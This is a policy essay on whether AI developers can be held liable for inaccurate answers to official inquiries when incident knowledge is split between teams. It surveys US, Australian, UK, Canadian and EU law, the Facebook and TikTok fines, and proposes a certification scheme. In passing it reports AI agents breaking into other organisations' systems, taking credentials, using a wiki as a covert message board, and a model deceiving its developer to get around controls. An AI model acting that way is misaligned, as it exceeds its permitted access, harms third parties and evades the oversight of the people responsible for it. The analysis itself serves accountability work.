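Suppose that in March the invented developer's security analyst records the agent's login to the university in an incident ticket. In June, investigators from a congressional committee ask the policy director whether any model has entered another organisation's system. The director has never seen the ticket and says no. The table sets out what a prosecutor would have to prove.

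| Theory | What the prosecutor must prove | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| One guilty employee | The director knew the answer was false, gave it wilfully and was acting at least partly for the company | Fails, because the director believed the answer |
| A guilty employee behind an innocent speaker | Somebody who knew about the login wilfully caused the director to deny it | Fails, unless someone who knew about the login also shaped the answer |
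| Wilful blindness | The director strongly suspected an incident and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it | Fails, unless the director had told security to keep such reports away |
| Collective knowledge | The company knew, through its staff, both about the login and about the denial | Proves that the company had the facts, but not that it acted wilfully |
| Collective intent | The company as a whole wilfully gave a false answer, even if no employee did | Most courts would reject it |
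| Obstruction | The company acted with an improper purpose to mislead a pending inquiry | Fails on the same evidence |

So on the basic facts, the company has probably not committed a federal crime, even though one search of its own ticket system would have produced the right answer.

The result can change if one person saw both teams' work. A company lawyer might have read the ticket in April and approved the director's briefing note in June. If the lawyer realised that the note was false and let it go ahead to protect the company, the director's honesty would not shield the company from liability. Federal law treats a person who wilfully causes someone else to carry out a criminal act as if they had done it themselves. An inquiry should therefore ask for every draft of an important answer, with the names of everyone who commented on it.

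Courts have refused to protect defendants just because the person who signed a false document was innocent. Nyquist and colleagues quote a 1986 ruling that any tax preparer could otherwise escape prosecution by "arranging for an innocent employee" to sign the false return. In a 2003 False Claims Act case, the Fourth Circuit refused to require that the employee who signed a certificate be the one who knew it was false. It feared that companies would otherwise set up separate offices just to sign certificates. But the court was unwilling to add together what innocent employees each knew.

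If the analyst hears about the hearing and tells the director the next day, but the director does nothing, the original answer was still honest. Silence is generally a crime under section 1001 only if the person had a legal duty to speak, and a voluntary questionnaire may not create one. Section 1505 might apply if the director stayed quiet to mislead the committee. A subpoena or agency order that lawfully requires corrections would make it easier to prosecute under either section.

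### When not knowing is deliberate

Wilful blindness is the most promising theory against a company that has arranged for its spokespeople to know little. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court described its two basic requirements. The defendant must believe that a fact is highly likely to exist, and must deliberately act to avoid learning it. Neither carelessness nor recklessness is enough.

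A secrecy rule that stops the policy team from reading incident tickets could have an innocent purpose, such as preventing leaks. It would look much less innocent if an executive had written, "Keep these away from the people who talk to Congress." An inquiry should find out who proposed the rule and why, and whether anybody warned that it would make the company's official answers unreliable. If managers kept the rule after such a warning, they would find it harder to call the unreliable answers an accident.

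This approach is also weak because an executive can avoid writing down the real reason, and a company can drift into ignorance without anyone choosing it. Prosecutors can then show only that the way the company was organised suited its managers, which may be suspicious but does not prove what anyone believed.

The Justice Department is unlikely to test the broader theories soon. In June 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then head of its criminal division, told a conference that foreign bribery cases should focus on individual misconduct rather than collective knowledge. At the same conference series that December, he and Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche stressed that prosecutors should generally seek a criminal resolution with a company only if they could also charge an individual, according to Nyquist and colleagues. Galeotti allowed for exceptions.

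That policy could change while prosecutors can still bring charges. They usually have five years to bring federal charges, so an answer given in June 2026 could still lead to a case in 2031, under a different administration. State prosecutors don't have to follow the policy. Nyquist and colleagues, whose firm defends companies, advise clients not to relax and to avoid appearing to exploit their own silos.

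### Australia looks at culture and systems

Under Australia's federal Criminal Code, prosecutors can prove that a company authorised or permitted an offence by showing that its culture encouraged, tolerated or led to the offence, or that the company failed to maintain a culture of compliance. "Culture" includes the policies and practices of the part of the company where the offence took place.

The Code also lets courts combine the conduct of several employees to prove that a company was negligent. Failing to provide adequate systems for conveying information to the people who need it can be evidence of negligence, and that description fits the case of the analyst and the policy director. But knowingly giving the government false information is not an offence of negligence, so a court could not use this provision to convict the invented developer of it. Prosecutors have also rarely used the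 rules on culture, which makes it hard to predict how a court would apply them.

These rules would have little effect on what a company tells an Australian parliamentary committee. Parliamentary privilege largely prevents courts from examining that evidence, and parliament punishes false testimony as contempt. The Code could more easily apply to a document such as OpenAI's September 2026 email to Services Australia, which wrongly said there was no evidence of access to credentials. But prosecutors would still have to prove that the company knew the statement was wrong, and nothing public suggests that the email's author did.

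Australian judges have also begun to look for a company's intentions in the way it works. In *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024), a civil case, the High Court upheld a finding that a private college had acted unconscionably. The college had removed two enrolment checks that protected students from signing up for courses, and large debts, that they did not want or understand. Justice James Edelman's separate judgment drew on "systems intentionality", the legal scholar Elise Bant's approach, in which a company's systems and practices reveal what it intends.

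Suppose the invented developer sends every official answer to its lawyers and policy staff for approval, but never to its security team. One wrong denial might be an oversight. If the company learns that the denial was wrong and keeps the same procedure, a court using Bant's approach could more readily infer that it was content to give answers that left out security incidents. Investigators could prove this from approval forms and meeting notes, without having to show what any individual was thinking. The approach is less useful for a single hurried reply, which may not reflect any system, and judges who apply it loosely could treat incompetence as intent.

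### Britain and Canada

British courts traditionally convicted a company of a crime of intent only if the guilty person was its "directing mind and will", usually a director or someone nearly as senior. This favoured large companies, where the people at the top are furthest from the details. Under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a company is also guilty of fraud, bribery or another economic crime if a senior manager commits it while acting within their authority. A senior manager is anyone with a significant role in running a substantial part of the business.

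The government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, was drafted to extend this rule to all offences. An inquiry should check which version of the rule was in force on the date of the answer. Both versions make it easier to link a guilty manager to the company, but neither lets a court find the company guilty by combining what several innocent people knew. The policy director in the invented example may well be a senior manager, but the company would not be guilty because the director did not knowingly lie.

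For offences of negligence, Canadian courts can treat the acts and omissions of several employees as if one person had committed them. To convict the company, the prosecutor must also show that the responsible senior officer, or the senior officers together, fell markedly below a reasonable standard of care in preventing the offence. Parliament added these rules to the Criminal Code after a 1992 explosion at the Westray coal mine killed 26 miners and the attempt to hold anyone criminally responsible failed.

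For offences that require knowledge or intent, Canadian prosecutors must still show that a senior officer committed the offence, directed others to commit it, or knew about it and failed to take all reasonable steps to stop it. The developer could be guilty if its head of security is a senior officer and helped write a denial that they knew was false, but not if the head of security never heard about the denial.

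Australia and Canada both let courts combine employees' conduct to prove carelessness, but use other tests for crimes that require knowledge. This distinction is sensible, because an organisation can fairly be called careless if its employees could have prevented a mistake by talking to each other.

### Does liability make companies share what they know?

Supporters of treating a company as knowing everything its employees know argue that companies will otherwise benefit from ignorance. If a developer isn't liable as long as its policy director hasn't seen the incident tickets, the easiest way to avoid liability is to make sure the director never sees them. A company that is treated as knowing what is in the tickets anyway has a reason to build a central register and check its answers against it.

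But the same rule gives companies a reason to write less down. An analyst who opens a ticket instead of closing the alert adds to what the company "knows". Anthropic's staff now know about every incident that its log search found, while a rival that never searched would have less knowledge to count against it. Strict liability for everything any employee knew could therefore punish the company that kept better records, unless the law also required its rivals to keep records and search them.

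There is little direct evidence about which effect is stronger, because federal prosecutors have used the doctrine too rarely for companies to have much experience of it. PG&E's case also suggests that the size of the penalty matters as much as the doctrine, since a company that makes billions of dollars a year will not reorganise itself to avoid a $3 million fine. That was the maximum for PG&E's six convictions, at $500,000 per count. Prosecutors had kept open the possibility of a $562 million fine, but dropped it without explanation while the jury was deliberating, according to AP's *Judge cuts potential fine after California pipeline blast* (2016).

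Other parts of the sentence may have got more attention inside PG&E. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Judgment in a Criminal Case* (2017) put the company on probation for five years with an outside monitor and required 10,000 hours of community service, at least 2,000 of them by senior staff. Unlike a fine, a monitor can reveal whether teams are sharing information.

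The D.C. Circuit's approach in SAIC's case probably gives companies the best incentives. It protects a company that made reasonable efforts to find the truth and still got it wrong, but not one whose structure shows that it didn't care. A developer that interviewed every team and searched its logs would be in a strong position, but one that checked a single inbox before sending its policy director to a hearing would have to explain why it thought that was enough. But recklessness can be difficult to prove, and section 1001 doesn't mention it. Legislators who want this standard for answers to official inquiries would have to write it into law, perhaps alongside penalties that don't require a guilty state of mind.

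Brent Fisse and John Braithwaite, two Australian scholars of corporate crime, proposed in the 1990s that courts should also judge a company by how it reacts after it discovers the harm. This suits AI developers because their first answers may be wrong for reasons nobody could have known. A company that corrects the record within days and changes its procedure has shown that the error was not its policy. If it waits until a journalist finds the ticket, a court could reasonably conclude that the error was its policy.

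An inquiry can publish its findings before courts resolve any of this. It can write that the security team recorded the login on 2 March, that in June the company denied any such incident, and that the director had not asked the security team. Calling the denial a lie requires evidence about a person's state of mind, so it is harder to justify, as the acquittal of Boeing's former chief technical pilot suggests. The inquiry should refer a case to prosecutors if it finds someone who knew about both the login and the denial, or evidence that a manager deliberately kept the two teams apart.

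## Require accurate answers by law, whoever knew

When the invented developer's policy director honestly denied the login that a security analyst had recorded, the company probably committed no crime, because prosecutors would have to prove scienter, or knowledge that the statement was false. Legislators can avoid this problem by making the company responsible for getting its answers right. A regulator then has to show that the answer was wrong and, under most laws of this kind, that the company was careless, but not that anyone lied.

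### Information requests under the EU's AI Act

The European Union already has such a law for AI developers. The two main provisions are *Article 91* of the AI Act, on information requests, and *Article 101*, on fines (European Commission online edition, current to 27 July 2026). Both apply to providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task.

Under Article 91, the Commission can request documents and any other information it needs to assess whether a provider is complying with the Act. The request must state its purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. A provider's lawyers can reply for it, but the provider remains "fully responsible" for what they write. A developer therefore can't excuse a wrong answer by showing that nobody told its law firm about an incident.

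The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. A company that took proper care therefore has a defence. But a company can be negligent even if none of its employees knew that the answer was wrong. In the invented case, the Commission could argue that a careful developer would have searched its incident tickets.

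Providers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The EU has postponed other parts of the Act, including the rules for high-risk AI systems, which will now apply from December 2027 and August 2028 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). The delay does not affect information requests.

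According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Each was titled "Simple request for information". In EU merger cases, a company can decline to answer a "simple" request but can be fined for a wrong answer. As worded, Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines both for failing to comply with a request and for answering incorrectly.

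*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests for information after the AI Office judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The first requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. The requests do not appear to have led to a fine for a wrong answer yet.

There is a dispute about how far the Commission can go, because the Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market, and the agents broke into other organisations during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents this as an open question. The argument for exemption is stronger for the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion than for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the lawyers who make that argument are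 right, the Commission may be unable to insist on answers about the models that outsiders know least about.

Even where the Act applies, a company can give an accurate but uninformative answer. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that providers still partly decide for themselves what compliance and safety mean. Officials still need to define "incident" and "model" in the question, even when the law requires an accurate answer.

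### Facebook's answers about WhatsApp

The Commission has long had a similar power over companies that want to merge. When Facebook applied in August 2014 for approval to buy the messaging service WhatsApp, the Commission considered whether Facebook could link the users of the two services. Facebook wrote in its application that it could not reliably match accounts on the two services automatically, and repeated this in September in reply to a request for information. The Commission approved the deal in October.

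The error came to light partly because of a paper that Facebook itself sent the European Commission on 30 June 2016. According to the Commission's *Final Report of the Hearing Officer*, the paper described planned features that would use a form of matching "not widely available in 2014". That wording suggests that some form of matching was available then. The Commission demanded an explanation four weeks later, and in August WhatsApp announced that it might link its users' phone numbers to their Facebook identities.

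At one stage Facebook insisted that it had "consistently provided accurate information". In March 2017 it admitted that its 2014 answers had been incorrect or misleading and that it had been negligent.

The European Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017) states that matching was already possible in 2014 and that "Facebook staff were aware" of this. The announcement does not identify those staff or say whether they helped to write the application. The Commission did not need to settle either point, or to disprove Facebook's claim that its errors were not intentional. It found the company "at least negligent" because some employees knew the answer and the company knew that the question mattered.

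The €110 million fine covered two infringements, one for the application and one for the later reply. The Commission considered both serious because they deprived it of relevant information. The answers had not changed its decision, because it had also assessed the merger on the assumption that matching was possible, but it fined Facebook anyway. It reduced the fine because Facebook admitted the infringement and gave up some procedural rights, which sped up the investigation.

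The legal maximum was 1% of turnover, and Daily Research News Online calculated that Facebook paid less than half of that. The fine was still far above the €50,000 cap per infringement under the EU's previous merger rules, and the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2017) called its size striking. But Facebook had agreed to pay about $19 billion for WhatsApp, so the fine added less than 1% to the price. A company that badly wants an approval might accept the risk of such a fine.

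### TikTok's undercount

A case at TikTok is closer to the invented one, because Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, published the dates when each team learned of the error. Ofcom had asked TikTok how many families used Family Pairing, which lets parents control some settings on a teenager's account. Ofcom's *Final Decision* (2024) gives this sequence, with the teams' names redacted.

| Date in 2023 | Event | Who at TikTok is known to have seen the problem |
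|---|---|---|
| 4 September | TikTok sends Ofcom the figures | Nobody |
| 10 November | "Team A" notices anomalies in the system that produced them | Team A |
| 13 November | TikTok replies to a letter asking it to confirm the figures, and raises no concern about accuracy | Team A |
| 18 November | Team A tells "Team B" | Teams A and B |
| 1 December | TikTok tells Ofcom | Teams A and B, and whoever wrote to Ofcom |

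Whoever replied on 13 November was probably in the same position as the policy director. A different team had known for three days that the figures might be wrong, but it did not tell Team B for another five days.

TikTok said it had intended to tell Ofcom once it had found the cause and checked the new data. OpenAI gave Australia a similar reason for its delay over the Medicare breach. Ofcom rejected TikTok's argument because TikTok knew that a report using the figures was almost ready. Ofcom had to remove the figures from the report, which it published on 14 December. TikTok did not produce replacements until 28 March 2024, and those covered February 2024 instead of spring 2023, so waiting for certainty would have taken a very long time.

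Ofcom found no evidence that TikTok had acted deliberately or recklessly. It blamed poor checking, since TikTok had a second source of data it could have compared with the first. It also expected TikTok to have a process for reporting errors to its regulatory staff, and then to Ofcom, as early as possible.

Ofcom fined TikTok £1,875,000, which was £2.5 million less a 25% discount for settling. In setting the amount, Ofcom considered TikTok's size, the disruption to Ofcom's work and the need to deter other companies. It also gave significant weight to the fact that TikTok had reported the error itself. Ofcom's *Investigation into TikTok's compliance with a statutory information request* (2023) says the penalty would otherwise have been "significantly higher". The fine was equal to about ten hours of TikTok's UK and EU turnover, and the publicity may have been a stronger incentive.

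### The US nuclear rule

Since the 1980s, a US federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.9, has required that whatever a nuclear licence holder tells the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) be "complete and accurate in all material respects". The same applies to records that the NRC requires it to keep. The NRC can find a violation without proving that anyone meant to mislead it, although it treats deliberate violations more severely. A federal appeals court had already ruled in 1978 that Virginia Electric could be penalised for false statements about a reactor site's geology, whether or not it knew they were false.

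The word "material" keeps the rule from punishing trivial slips, which even a regulator can make. Ofcom's decision about TikTok's inaccurate data sets the penalty at £1,875,000, but the paragraph ordering payment gives it as £1,850,000.

The rule also requires operators to volunteer information with significant implications for public safety. They must notify the NRC within two working days of identifying it. This duty starts only when somebody recognises that the information is significant, so it can fail when knowledge is divided among staff. The OpenAI staff who saw agents using the internet in May might not have triggered the duty.

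A duty of accuracy does not guarantee accurate answers. The operator of Davis-Besse, the Ohio nuclear plant where acid ate into the reactor's lid, was subject to the rule when it gave the NRC incomplete and inaccurate information. The NRC fined the company in 2005, and in 2006 the company paid $28 million under an agreement to avoid prosecution.

### Duties that begin before anyone asks

A company that starts collecting facts only when it receives an official inquiry will often miss some. Several newer laws require AI developers to do part of this work in advance.

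California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, protects whistleblowers, but its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that develop the models trained with the most computing power. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, these companies must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of those models. To write the summary properly, somebody has to ask staff how the company is using its unreleased models.

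SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A false statement by an honest executive who never asked the security team might be made in good faith but not be reasonable. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

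New York's RAISE Act is similar but has a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Its maximum penalty rises from $1 million to $3 million for repeat violations. The amended act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody can rely on it in an inquiry held in December 2026.

AI developers can follow the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes a commitment in the code that requires a company to assign people to oversee risks, own them, support and monitor their management, and provide assurance that this management works. The company must give these people enough staff, money and computing power, and access to information.

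The code comes closest of all these measures to dealing with compartmentalization. If the person responsible for assurance can't read incident tickets, the company is arguably not doing what it promised. But the four jobs concern managing risk, and none includes preparing a company-wide answer for officials. A developer could add that task to the assurance job with fairly little extra work.

### Would these laws have caught the 2026 incidents?

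Nolan quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, who said in September that the transparency laws passed in the US so far "wouldn't actually cover these events". He seems to be right about incident reports. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* says Californian officials found that the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

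SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. So an agent breaking into a company and stealing passwords may not qualify.

Johnston's criticism applies less well to the other duties. A developer that wrote to the state about its internal use could violate SB 53 if it made a misleading claim about its monitoring. The ban on such claims does not cover silence, though, and a quarterly summary could omit a small break-in because it was not catastrophic.

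The EU did better on the largest incident, Hugging Face. OpenAI notified the AI Office, and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act required it to. He also warns that future incidents may not be reportable. The Act requires "serious incidents" to be reported without undue delay, but does not make clear how serious an incident must be.

A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that, by mid-September, OpenAI had made no formal report about RubyGems, an online library of software (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Outside researchers said that OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there in May. OpenAI said that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted attack. An unconfirmed attack is hard to classify, but a regulator would still want to know that the company was looking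 into it.

Press accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported its agents' use of the German wiki as a message board. Nolan wrote on 7 September that the Commission had confirmed receiving an incident report about it, but Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported it. The Commission may have been referring to an informal notice, or one outlet may have misunderstood. An inquiry should ask the AI Office for the date and title of any report.

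Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that, overall, companies decide how, when and what to report. A lower threshold would help, but reporting deadlines would still usually start only when the company discovers an incident.

One solution is to copy the US rule on breaches of patients' health data. It treats a hospital as having discovered a breach on the first day that any member of its workforce, other than the person responsible, knew of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. Under the same wording, the deadline for reporting an AI incident would run from when an analyst opened a ticket, even if the policy team heard about the incident months later. If the only evidence was in logs nobody had read, the regulator could ask when a reasonable search would have found it.

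### Making executives sign

Another approach is to make a senior person vouch for the answer. After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires a public company's chief executive and finance chief to sign a certificate with each quarterly and annual report. The certificate states that, to their knowledge, the report contains no materially untrue statement and fairly presents the company's finances.

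That alone would do little about divided knowledge, because an uninformed executive could sign honestly. The law therefore also requires executives to certify that they are responsible for the company's internal controls and have designed them so that other employees tell them material information. An executive who signs without any system for collecting that information has made a false statement about the controls, even if they believe the accounts.

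Many companies responded by having lower-level managers sign certificates too. A regional finance manager certifies the region's figures, a divisional head relies on the regional certificates, and the chief executive relies on the divisional ones. The law does not require these "sub-certificates", but they give each executive some protection and create a record of who checked what.

Evidence is mixed on whether certification made company accounts more accurate. In 2002 the US Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the heads of several hundred large companies to swear to their recent accounts. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem found in 2007 that investors hardly reacted to whether a company had certified on time. Beverly Hirtle of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that bank shares rose after certification, particularly at banks that outsiders found hard to assess. Both studies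 measured what investors believed, which is only indirect evidence about accuracy.

Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) studied company accounts and found that, after Sarbanes-Oxley, companies did less to flatter their profits through accounting estimates but more through business decisions such as cutting research spending. The law also tightened auditing and other controls at about the same time, so it is hard to attribute the change to the signatures. An AI developer might similarly keep an accurate inventory but move awkward projects into categories that the inventory leaves out.

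Prosecutors also found that signing a false statement does not prove the signer knew it was false. Richard Scrushy, who had run the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to face trial under the new certification law. Five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in its fraud, but Scrushy's lawyers argued that subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. Certification is probably more useful for making executives ask questions than for convicting them.

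### What could go wrong

Companies that face fines for incomplete answers may report everything. US banks and other financial businesses file more than four million reports of suspicious transactions a year, and critics have long complained that banks file many of theirs mainly to protect themselves. An AI regulator with a small staff could miss a break-in among thousands of reports of harmless oddities. The regulator can reduce this risk by asking for full reports of serious events and a count of the rest.

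A duty of accuracy could also delay companies' answers. TikTok waited for better data, and a developer's lawyers might recommend waiting too. Ofcom said that a company unsure of its figures should send them with a clear explanation of the problem. The law should protect such provisional answers if the company corrects them promptly, and should reduce the penalty for a company that reports its own error.

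Scapegoating is a harder problem. Managers can use sub-certificates to shift blame to an engineer who had a day to check six months of records. Each person should therefore certify only the records they control, and be able to list doubts without a manager's approval. Someone senior should remain responsible for the whole process. The UK's Online Safety Act does something like this for the services it regulates. Ofcom can require a company to name a senior manager, who may commit an offence by failing to take all reasonable steps to prevent certain failures to answer properly.

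Employees who see a false certificate also need somewhere to report it. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool, which employees could use to submit a copy of the ticket that the company left out.

The burden on small companies depends on how legislators write the rule. California limits its heaviest duties to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The EU caps fines at €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million could in theory be fined three-quarters of it, but this is very unlikely because the Commission must keep fines proportionate. A small developer also has fewer teams to ask. The main difficulty arises when it runs many agents, which can produce more logs than its staff can search. A regulator might then accept a random sample of the logs.

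### A certificate for internal models

A developer could attach the following certificate to its inventory of internal deployments. The inventory would use the table of models, users, access and incidents specified in a well-drafted question.

> **Certificate of internal AI models**
>
> **Period:** 1 January to 30 June 2026. **Date of inventory:** 10 July 2026.
>
> 1. The attached inventory covers every model, checkpoint and derivative that the company ran during the period for any purpose, except those listed in item 4.
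> 2. Staff compared the company's stored models with its computing and access records. The attached note explains every difference they could not resolve.
> 3. Each person in the table below checked the records they control and signed for them.
> 4. The company did not check the following models, teams, contractors, logs or dates: ______.
> 5. I am responsible for the process that produced this inventory. I have read every exception, and I know of no instruction to withhold information from the people who prepared it.
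> 6. The company will correct any material error within 14 days after any employee learns of it.
>
> Signed: chief executive; head of security.

For the invented developer, the table under item 3 might include these entries:

| Signer | Records checked | Incidents found | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of computing | Stored models, running jobs | None | Two checkpoints with no known owner |
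| Head of security | Incident tickets, network records | One: university login, 2 March | Network records before 15 January deleted |
| Head of testing | Test results, agent logs for March | One: university login, 2 March | Agent logs from April onwards not searched |
| Policy director | Letters and briefings to governments | None | None |

The chief executive certifies the process in item 5, not the accuracy of every row, which no one person could vouch for. If the head of testing overlooks an incident after a reasonable search, the company should correct the inventory and face no penalty. If the chief executive signs item 5 after telling security to keep its tickets from the policy team, the chief executive has personally made a false statement.

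A non-statutory inquiry can only request this certificate, but a company that already collects sub-certificates for its accounts will struggle to argue that the method is unworkable. The policy director should read the other signers' entries before answering any question about incidents. In the invented case, two of those entries record the login that the director was about to deny.
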